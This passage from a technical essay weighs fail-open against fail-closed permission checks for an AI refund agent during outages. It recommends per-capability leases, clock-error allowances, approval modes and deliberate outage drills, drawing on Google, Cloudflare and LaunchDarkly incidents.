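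Refusing also gives an opening to a different attacker, someone who wants to stop all the shop's refunds and could do so by flooding the flag service with traffic. Langley had the same worry about hard-fail. Security engineers have long treated keeping authorised people out as a violation, alongside stealing information and altering it. So the third premise supports refusal only where the shop has more to fear from people who want the refunds to continue than from people who want them to stop.

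### What browsers do now

Website owners could ask for hard-fail by requesting a certificate with a marker called Must-Staple, which required the website to supply a recent OCSP reply along with the certificate. Hardly anybody used it. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to End OCSP Support in 2025* explains that owners didn't want their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority by number of certificates, planned to refuse requests for the marker from 7 May 2025. Its *Ending OCSP* says that "a very small percentage" of its subscribers used the marker.

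Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 for reasons other than soft-fail. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each request reveals to the certificate authority which website someone is visiting. The other reason was the work of running a service that had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak.

To check whether a certificate has been revoked, browsers have moved from asking a server to reading a local list. Chrome receives a list of selected revocations and generally does not ask certificate authorities' servers, according to Chromium's *CRLSets*. Firefox stores a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in public certificate logs and updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the Firefox download at 300 kB a day and estimates that Chrome's list holds about 1% of all revocations,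 or 35,000 of four million. Firefox's list came to Android in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025).

A local list makes the café attack harder. The thief can still block updates, but the customer's browser probably received the revocation at home. Langley pointed out in 2012 that an attacker would have to block updates constantly from the moment of the revocation to prevent that. An SDK's local copy gives an agent the same protection against a brief interruption, but less protection against an intruder who stays on the agent's machine and can block updates for days.

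The industry has also shortened certificate lifetimes. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. All four browser makers that voted and 25 of the 30 certificate authorities were in favour, and the other five authorities abstained. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027, according to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. Let's Encrypt announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that website owners can choose certificates that last 160 hours.

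CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) justifies shorter certificate lifetimes partly by the unreliability of revocation services. It describes browsers' enforcement of expiry dates as "incredibly reliable". An attacker who blocks a revocation check can't extend a certificate past its expiry date.

Browsers now rely on their latest information for a while, then refuse at a fixed date. If a revocation never arrives, a stolen key with a 160-hour certificate is useful for less than a week, compared with up to 398 days for a key with a longer-lived certificate. The third premise is therefore a strong argument against continuing indefinitely, but a much weaker one against continuing briefly.

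### The case for continuing

The argument for continuing has four premises:

1. Refusing turns the failure of one dependency into a general outage.
2. Agents that halt can leave work half done.
3. Some capabilities protect people or systems, so refusing them does harm.
4. Operators may remove a check that often blocks good work.

If these hold, the enforcement point should go on using the last permission it received.

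### One failed dependency

*Governed MCP* (2026) proposes a gateway that uses a language model to assess every tool call. If the model is unavailable, for instance because it has run out of memory, the gateway refuses every call from every agent until the model recovers. At the shop, this would stop order lookups and emails to customers as well as refunds.

Google suffered an outage of this kind on 12 June 2025. Its Service Control program helps check whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and stays within the customer's usage quota. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the outage to a policy change with blank fields, which Google's systems copied around the world within seconds. Service Control had no code for handling blank fields, so it crashed repeatedly, and customers' requests returned errors.

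The crash had much the same effect as a fail-closed rule, although nobody had decided that a blank quota field should stop requests. Google has since committed to dividing Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check fails.

Allowing a request when it can't be checked is easy to defend for quotas, because at worst some customers use more than their share for a few hours. The same reasoning would not justify letting a stranger read a customer's files. Google's report doesn't separate quota checks from permission checks.

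Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with one bad file. Cloudflare's network passes visitors' requests on to its customers' websites. One of its programs scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can write rules that block bots. Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a data file for this program doubled in size and exceeded a fixed limit. What happened next depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that passes requests on, a customer was using:

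| Proxy | Response to the bad file | What visitors experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version | Stopped with an error | Error pages |
| Older version, website blocks bots | Gave every request a score of zero | Many real people could not get in |
| Older version, website does not use the score | Gave every request a score of zero | No effect |

The older proxy had the same weakness as a flag check that returns a default value without an error. It returned a score of zero, and the customers' rules treated the zero as a real score and blocked people.

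Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the proxy should have let the traffic through with an acceptable default score. According to Cloudflare's later account of the finished repairs, its systems now use the last good configuration where they can. Where they can't, Cloudflare has decided case by case whether they fail open or closed, based on whether reduced service is better than none. For a bot filter, reduced service is clearly better, since the alternative in November was about three hours of error pages.

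In the same outage, most people could not log in through Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can reach their applications. These refusals did protect the applications, because nobody whose login failed got in. But people who had already logged in kept their access, and changes that administrators made to Access settings failed or spread very slowly. A company that tried to tighten its rules during the outage might have been unable to remove people who were already logged in.

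A second outage, on 5 December 2025, began when Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch to turn off some test rules. The older proxy skipped the rules, as intended, but then looked for their results and failed when it found none. Customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) promised to replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" throughout the systems that carry customers' traffic, and expected some services to let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. An operator who withdraws a capability is also changing a configuration, so it is worth testing whether the enforcement point keeps working after the change.

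Google and Cloudflare also decided to release configuration changes in stages, with time to detect a fault before it spreads. This makes such outages less likely, but a revocation released in stages takes longer to propagate. An operator could exempt kill switches from staged release, but would risk another outage like the one on 5 December.

These outages are good evidence that refusing does a lot of harm when every request depends on one check, but weak evidence about refunds, because wrongly admitting a bot does far less harm than wrongly paying a refund. An operator who sets the rule separately for each capability can shrink the outage without allowing refunds when permission cannot be checked.

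Continuing on old information does not always keep a system running, either. On 18 July 2025, part of Google's network lost its control connection but kept forwarding traffic. Customers noticed nothing until the layout of the network changed and traffic took poor routes, which caused congestion and lost data, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). Old information is useful only until something important changes, and during an outage the system may have no way to detect the change.

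### Half-finished work

One refusal can make later steps fail. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks agents' tool calls against formally verified rules. In its medical test tasks, the guardrail refused to let agents register patients, and most of the later calls then failed because the patient didn't exist. A rule caused these refusals, but a lost connection could lead to the same chain of failures.

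The refund agent might cancel an order just before it loses contact with the flag service and then be unable to return the money. The best way to address this is to have separate rules for starting and finishing a task. While the gate cannot verify permission, the agent could stop cancelling orders but still pay refunds on those it has already cancelled. If each of the shop's 100 agents has one such order open, at most 100 refunds go out on the old permission, however long the outage lasts.

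This compromise works only if the software can identify which tasks were already open and 100 doubtful refunds are acceptable. It would be a poor rule for the coding agent that has been garbling addresses, because finishing its task means deleting the correct copy.

### Capabilities that protect

A robot that loses contact with its permission service should still be able to stop moving. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by a language model, refuses ordinary actions when it can't check permission. A small set of emergency actions can be permitted in advance: stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for their use.

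For the shop, the equivalent actions might be to hold a suspicious payment and to pass a case to a person. An agent that repairs the network needs an exemption even more, because if it must ask the flag service before acting, it can never repair a fault that cuts it off from that service.

In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept its staff from the tools they needed, which slowed the repairs. In November, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings either, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

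Those who favour refusing can accept all this, because it justifies a short list of exceptions rather than a general rule that the agent may continue. The exceptions need to be chosen carefully. Holding a payment protects the shop from fraud, but an agent that wrongly holds every payment stops the shop from doing business. *AuthGuard-R* also warns against a fallback in which the robot carries out the model's raw command because the program that checks permission has crashed. An exemption should name the actions it permits, and all others should be refused.

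### Whether operators would remove the check

The fourth premise is a prediction about how people will react to a fail-closed check. If the check stops the shop's refunds every week because of network faults, a frustrated manager may have it removed, leaving the shop without protection when it needs it.

The evidence for this is indirect. Website owners who avoided Must-Staple were declining to adopt a strict check rather than removing one they already had. After Cloudflare's November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, including who had approved emergency changes to their network routes and whether they planned to undo those changes or had let them become permanent. The questions show that a security specialist considered the danger real, but they don't show how many companies had made such changes.

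Frequent refusals could frustrate operators. *LEANGUARD* reports 15,291 stopped calls in test tasks that involved no attack, 61.7% of which failed because the agent lacked authority or approval. The agents had permission only to read, so such refusals were expected, but a team that saw thousands of them in its logs might still conclude that the guardrail was broken.

Even if the prediction is right, the shop has remedies other than failing open. A more reliable connection would reduce wrongful refusals. An emergency override that records who used it and expires after an hour would give the manager a less drastic option than removing the check. If managers used the override every week, the shop would learn that its flag service is too unreliable for a fail-closed rule.

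### Questions of fact and questions about the capability

Some of these disagreements would end if the operator had better information. Others would remain, because the right answer for refunds is wrong for order lookups. The shop could sort them like this:

| Question | What the answer depends on | How the shop could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Would staff notice wrongful refunds during an outage? | Facts | Cut off a test agent, switch its flag off, and time how long staff take to notice |
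| Can anyone who gains from refunds cut the connection? | Facts | List every person and program that can change the network settings |
| How often does contact fail, and for how long? | Facts | Read the connection logs |
| Do managers remove or bypass the check? | Facts | Review changes to the enforcement point after each outage |
| Can the shop reverse a wrongful action? | The capability | Try to reverse a test action |
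| Does a delay do lasting harm? | The capability | Look for deadlines, such as the time when parcels leave |
| Does the action itself prevent harm? | The capability | Ask what would happen if nobody took it |
| Does stopping leave a task half done? | The capability and the point in the task | Stop a test run after each step |

The facts that bear on whether to refuse or allow the agent can change without anyone editing a flag. For example, moving the enforcement point from the agent's machine to a gateway may stop an intruder from causing the outage, which would remove one reason to refuse.

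The right choice can differ between capabilities of the same agent, so a single fail-closed or fail-open setting for the whole agent will probably be wrong for at least one of them. Order lookups change no data and customers expect them at once, so there is a strong case for allowing them, although a lookup can still disclose private details to the wrong person. Deleting an address table is irreversible and can nearly always wait, so it should be refused. The agent should be able to pass a case to a person during any outage.

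Refunds are an intermediate case. The shop can recover only some wrongful payments, and most customers can wait half an hour for a refund but not a week. If the flag's last known value was "on", paying is reasonable one minute after the agent loses contact with the flag service but hard to justify a day later, so the operator has to choose a time limit as well as a default.

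## Choosing how long an agent may continue without contact

An enforcement point that has lost contact with the flag service cannot detect that the operator has switched refunds off. More retries or better messages don't help because, as Liu and colleagues point out, no protocol can deliver new information to an enforcement point that is unreachable. The only dependable limit on how long it keeps using an old permission is an expiry time set before the connection failed.

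That expiry time is both the longest a revocation can take to reach the enforcement point and the longest the agent may continue during an outage. An operator who wants revocations to take effect within five minutes, even if the network fails, must accept that refunds will stop after five minutes without contact.

### The refund agent in a two-hour outage

Suppose the refund agent's enforcement point loses contact at 09:59, the operator switches refunds off at 10:00, and contact returns at 11:59. The agent requests a refund every 20 seconds throughout. The last column shows the downside of each rule in the same outage if nobody switches refunds off.

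| Rule without contact | Refunds paid after the switch-off | Legitimate refunds delayed if there is no switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-static with no time limit | 357 | 0 |
| Five-minute lease | At most 12 | At least 345 |
| Immediate refusal | 0 | 360 |

If the enforcement point renewed the lease just before losing contact, the lease runs out at 10:04 and permits 12 refunds. If the last renewal was earlier, it permits fewer.

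Immediate refusal works this well only if the enforcement point detects the lost connection at once. An SDK that takes five minutes to detect a dead stream would also let 12 refunds through. A lease doesn't have this weakness because it expires unless it is renewed, even if nothing has detected a fault.

### How a lease works

The idea of a lease comes from file storage. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. In the paper's example, a workstation fetches a program from a central server with a ten-second lease. If the user runs the program again five seconds later, the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server. When somebody installs a new version, the server waits until each leaseholder has approved the change or its lease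 has expired, so a crashed workstation delays the installation by ten seconds at most.

A flag service can grant permissions in the same way. It sends "refunds are on for the next five minutes" instead of "refunds are on", and keeps renewing the grant. When the operator switches refunds off, the service stops renewing. It can also send the "off" value at once, which normally arrives within seconds. If that message doesn't arrive, the operator can wait five minutes, plus a margin for clock errors, and conclude without a receipt that the enforcement point is refusing new refunds. A lease does not stop refunds that passed the check earlier and may still be waiting in a queue.

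*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) reports a test of a related design with live agents. A supervising agent regularly signs a short message, and services refuse any worker agent that can't show a recent one. After the supervisor was shut down, five workers made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none, within the design's limit of 20 seconds. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds measured and could have continued for most of the hour. They made about four calls a second in both tests, so the difference in total calls comes from the expiry time.

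### Clock errors

The flag service and the enforcement point each measure the lease on their own clock. If the enforcement point's clock runs slow, or the flag service's runs fast, the enforcement point keeps paying refunds after the lease has expired on the flag service's clock. The opposite errors make the lease expire too early at the enforcement point, which causes needless refusals but no unauthorised refunds.

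Gray and Cheriton allow for this by having the holder use less time than the server granted:

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the lease length the server grants, and t_c is the length the holder may use. The message's travel time is m_prop, the processing time at each end is m_proc, and the allowance for clock error is ε. With a five-minute lease, 0.1 seconds for the message and a one-second clock allowance, the enforcement point can use the lease for 300 − 0.1 − 1 = 298.9 seconds. With the same deductions, a one-second lease would leave no usable time.

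Deochake measured the effect of allowing too little for clock error. With the recommended settings, a worker could act for up to 40 seconds after its supervisor stopped. That time rose to 70 seconds when the checking service's clock was 30 seconds slow, and fell to zero when the clock was 30 seconds fast.

The two clocks don't have to show the same time if the flag service sends a duration instead of an end time. The enforcement point can then use a timer, and only the timer's speed matters. According to Deochake, an ordinary uncorrected computer clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, or 0.006 seconds in five minutes. *LeaseGuard* (2025), a lease design for replicated databases, works mostly with such timers, as long as every machine has an upper limit for the drift.

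The timer should start when the enforcement point sends its renewal request, not when the reply arrives. Otherwise a reply that spent a minute in transit would add a minute to the lease. If an agent can change its machine's clock, the timer also has to use a clock that nobody can set back.

Even an accurate timer can't prevent every late action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a program that runs short of memory, pauses, and resumes after its lease has expired, and a change that is sent before the lease expires but arrives afterwards. If the program paused between checking the lease and requesting a refund, the refund would go out even if the lease had expired during the pause. The shop can include the lease's end time in each payment request and have the payment service refuse requests that arrive after it. This again requires reasonably synchronised clocks, but only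 for that check.

### Renewing before the lease runs out

Renewing each lease before it ends prevents a fault of a few seconds at the wrong moment from stopping refunds. If the enforcement point renews a lease of length L at intervals of g, it has at least L − g left on the lease when contact fails. A five-minute lease renewed every 30 seconds therefore covers any interruption shorter than four and a half minutes, and a revocation still takes effect within five minutes.

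*Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across clouds and small devices, tested this with five-second leases on its list of available routes. Routes renewed every two seconds stayed on the list in all 240 checks, while unrenewed routes disappeared 5.0 to 5.3 seconds after registration.

Early renewal creates traffic even when the agent is idle, as Gray and Cheriton warn. Renewing every 30 seconds means 120 requests an hour, compared with 180 if the shop asked the flag service before every refund. At this refund rate, a lease saves little traffic, but it lets refunds continue when the flag service is briefly unreachable.

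Several renewals per lease also protect against scattered message losses. In Deochake's simulation, the network randomly lost 10% of the supervisor's messages. Services that accepted messages up to 10 seconds old wrongly refused 1.11% of requests, compared with 0.15% for those that accepted messages up to 30 seconds old. In a real outage, however, every renewal fails, so only a longer lease keeps the agent working.

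### A rule for the length of the lease

The following rule is a simple illustration, not an established formula. It compares the cost of stopping with the expected harm of continuing, using three numbers:

- c is the cost per hour of stopping the capability.
- h is the harm per hour if the agent goes on using the capability after a revocation.
- r is the number of revocations per hour, on average.

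If revocations come at random, the chance that one has happened in t hours without contact is about r × t, as long as that number is small. Continuing does harm only if there has been a revocation, so the expected harm is r × t × h per hour. It grows with every hour of silence, while the cost of stopping stays at c. Continuing is the cheaper choice until the two are equal:

t = c / (r × h)

The refund agent's 180 refunds of $80 come to $14,400 an hour. Suppose the shop adds staff time for recovering the money and sets h at $20,000. Stopping refunds costs $200 an hour in complaints and extra work, and the shop switches refunds off about once a month (720 hours). The limit is then 200 × 720 / 20,000 = 7.2 hours. At that point, there is a 1% chance that somebody has switched refunds off, so the expected cost of continuing is 1% of $20,000 an hour, which equals the $200 an hour cost of stopping.

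For an agent that could do $2 million of harm an hour, perhaps by corrupting customer records, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.072 hours, or 4.3 minutes. If stopping costs at least as much as the harm, as it may for an alarm, continuing is always cheaper.

### Where the rule fails

The weakest assumption is that revocations are unrelated to outages. An incident at a cloud provider can both corrupt the data an agent relies on and take down the flag service. The Google Cloud and Cloudflare outages took down many services at once. The operator is therefore more likely to need to revoke a capability during an outage, when the revocation is least likely to reach the agent.

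Flag services do fail this way. On 20 October 2025, a major failure at Amazon's cloud left some customers unable to log in to LaunchDarkly or change their flags, according to LaunchDarkly's *What happened, what we learned, and how we're improving*. During the recovery, LaunchDarkly made a change that caused up to about 99% of server SDK connections to fail, and streaming in the US took about 12 hours to recover fully. Two months later, a smaller rise in SDK errors also seemed to come from a supplier's incident, according to LaunchDarkly's *Investigating* (2025).

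The rule should therefore use the rate of revocations during outages rather than the average over a quiet year. If the shop is a hundred times as likely to switch refunds off during an outage, r rises to one revocation per 7.2 hours, and the limit falls from 7.2 hours to 4.3 minutes, as it did when the harm rose a hundredfold.

The shop probably doesn't know r well enough to choose between those answers. Suppose it has 720 hours of records with one revocation. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be from one in 129 hours to one in about 28,000 hours, and the rule would give limits from 1.3 hours to 12 days. A shop that has never switched refunds off would estimate r as zero, so the rule would set no limit.

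The rule is also based only on averages. If somebody switches refunds off just after contact fails, a 7.2-hour lease lets the agent do $144,000 of harm. A shop that can't afford this can set a maximum loss per incident, M, and use a second limit of M / h, which doesn't depend on r. With M at $1,700 and h at $20,000 an hour, the second limit is about five minutes. The shop should use whichever limit is shorter.

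Both limits assume that harm builds up steadily. An agent that speeds up does more harm per hour than the shop planned for, which is a reason to add an action budget. Some actions, such as deleting a table or emailing a customer's details to a stranger, do all their harm at once. No lease is short enough for these, so the enforcement point should refuse them unless it can confirm permission at that moment.

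Comparing capabilities is still useful. A shop can rarely say whether r is one in 100 hours or one in 1,000, but it can usually say that a wrong database write does far more harm than a wrong draft.

A short lease can also cost money. In the LaunchDarkly outage, a five-minute lease could have stopped an American shop's refunds for about 12 hours, at a cost of $2,400 in this example. Earlier that day, server SDKs still had normal contact with the flag service, but some operators couldn't log in. No lease would have helped then, because the service would have kept renewing the "on" setting. Operators need a second way to stop the agent that doesn't use the flag service, such as disabling its credential at the payment company.

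### Defaults by capability

These settings are starting points for the shop, not measured optima:

| Capability | When to check permission | Lease | After the lease runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public data | At session start | 24 hours | Continue and log it |
| Drafting messages | At the start of each task | 8 hours | Continue, but send nothing |
| Issuing refunds | At each call, and at payment where possible | 5 minutes | Save the request and tell the customer it is pending |
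| Writing to a production database | At commit | None: confirm each write | Finish or undo the current step, then pause |
| Raising an alarm | No check that can block it | No expiry | Continue, with a limit on repeated alarms |

Reading public data changes nothing and reveals nothing private, so a day of outdated permission does little harm. But a day is too long if the operator revokes this permission because the agent is flooding a website with requests. A limit on requests per minute would be a better safeguard in that case. Drafts are safe only while something prevents the agent from sending them, so the table treats sending as a separate capability.

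Refunds get five minutes because of the $1,700 limit on losses, although the average rate suggests 7.2 hours. For database writes, even the rule's 4.3 minutes is too long, since one bad write can be permanent. Stopping alarms is riskier than leaving them on, because a missing alarm can let a fire or a fraud continue, while a false one wastes somebody's time.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a finer scale for temporary permissions. Each minute that an agent holds extra authority uses up part of a budget, and more powerful authority uses it up faster. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. This gives the agent's planner a reason to hand back powerful permissions early. If it does, fewer of them will be active when contact fails. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether models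 respond to this incentive.

The table also has to cover a program that starts during an outage and has no lease. Such a program should behave as if its lease had expired. If it saves its flags to disk, it must save the lease's expiry time with them, because otherwise each restart would start a new five-minute lease.

The flag's name and default value have to match the table. In *How should I implement a kill switch for a critical production feature?*, Casalboni (2026) recommends flags such as disable-recommendations, which fail open. Failing open would suit the alarm but not refunds or database writes.

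### What the agent can do after the lease runs out

A session can continue after the lease ends. FeatBit's *Fallback Behavior for AI Feature Flags* lists three choices for an agent's tools when a flag can't be read safely: making them read-only, requiring a person's approval, or stopping them.

In read-only mode, the refund agent can still look up orders and answer questions, but the enforcement point blocks every tool that changes something. Read-only access to customer records can still cause harm if the agent can send messages, because the agent can pass on what it reads.

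In approval mode, the agent drafts each refund and a person decides whether to approve it. This helps only if the person has newer information than the enforcement point. A manager who hasn't heard that the operator switched refunds off at 10:00 will approve them, just as the old flag would allow them. The shop therefore needs a way for approvers to ask the operator whether refunds are still allowed, such as a phone number, and a rule that they ask before approving the first refund of an outage.

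The other problem is volume. At 180 drafts an hour and a minute for each, the shop needs three people doing nothing else. Under that pressure, people can start approving drafts without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of a coding agent's permission requests, although many were presumably harmless. Surapani and colleagues warn that asking too often leads people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. The shop can keep the number of reviews manageable by sending people only the urgent cases and saving the rest.

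Saving and pausing suits work that can wait. Google's Chubby, a service that helps programs coordinate, has worked this way since the 2000s. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes leases that Chubby normally extends by 12 seconds at a time. When a program's lease runs out, Chubby's software library notifies the program that its session is "in jeopardy" and blocks its calls to the service. If contact returns within 45 seconds, the program continues where it stopped; otherwise, the session ends. The waiting period lets programs avoid a slow restart after every brief fault.

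*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) applies the same idea to simulations that agents launch on supercomputers. A supervising program freezes each part of the job when its lease lapses and resumes it when a new lease arrives. Freezing works for a calculation, but an agent frozen halfway through a database change could leave records locked and block other users. The software should therefore pause the shop's coding agent between batches.

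For refunds, the software should save the order number, the amount and the steps already taken. When contact returns, it can't simply run the saved requests. It has to:

1. obtain the current flag value and a new lease,
2. check that nobody has refunded the order in the meantime,
3. check that the order hasn't changed,
4. release the refunds gradually, so that staff can stop them if something looks wrong.

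*HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, enforces part of this. If an agent comes back with an expired lease, the coordinating agent rejects its command, and the returning agent must fetch the current state and request new authorization. In the two-hour outage, at least 345 saved refunds would be waiting at 11:59. If the operator had switched refunds off at 10:00, the software would read the "off" value in the first step and pay none of them.

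### Cutting contact on purpose

A five-minute lease in a settings file doesn't prove that refunds stop after five minutes. A relay may keep renewing it from an old copy, or one program may ignore it. The shop can find out by causing an outage, first with test payments:

1. Note the time of the last successful renewal, then block only the connection that carries flag updates. The agent, the payment service and the clocks must keep working, as they did in Liu and colleagues' test, because otherwise a refund might fail for some unrelated reason.
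2. Switch refunds off.
3. Request a small test refund every second through every gateway.
4. Find the last refund in the payment company's own records and compare its time with the end of the lease.
5. Restore contact, and check that the enforcement point receives "off" and that no saved refund goes out.

Suppose the last renewal was at 10:00:00, the switch-off was at 10:01:00, and payment takes five seconds. The last refund should appear by 10:05:05. If the records show one at 10:12, something extended the lease. The first refusal doesn't show that all refunds have stopped, since one gateway may refuse at 10:05 while another keeps paying.

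The shop should repeat the test with harder faults. It can restart the agent's program while contact is down, cut the relay off from the flag service but leave the agent connected to the relay, or drop messages silently instead of closing the connection. It can also run the test with refunds left on to measure how many customers have to wait, how many cases reach a person and how long the backlog takes to clear, which gives the shop a real figure for c.

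Tests need to be repeated because code that rarely runs tends to become unreliable. Burrows reports that Chubby's code for switching to a new main server, which ran far less often than the rest, was the source of many bugs. Casalboni advises testing a kill switch before release, then in production at a quiet hour, and repeating the test on a schedule. After its October outage, LaunchDarkly promised to make its quarterly recovery tests more realistic. A realistic test for the shop would require the operator to stop the refunds without being able to log in to the flag service.
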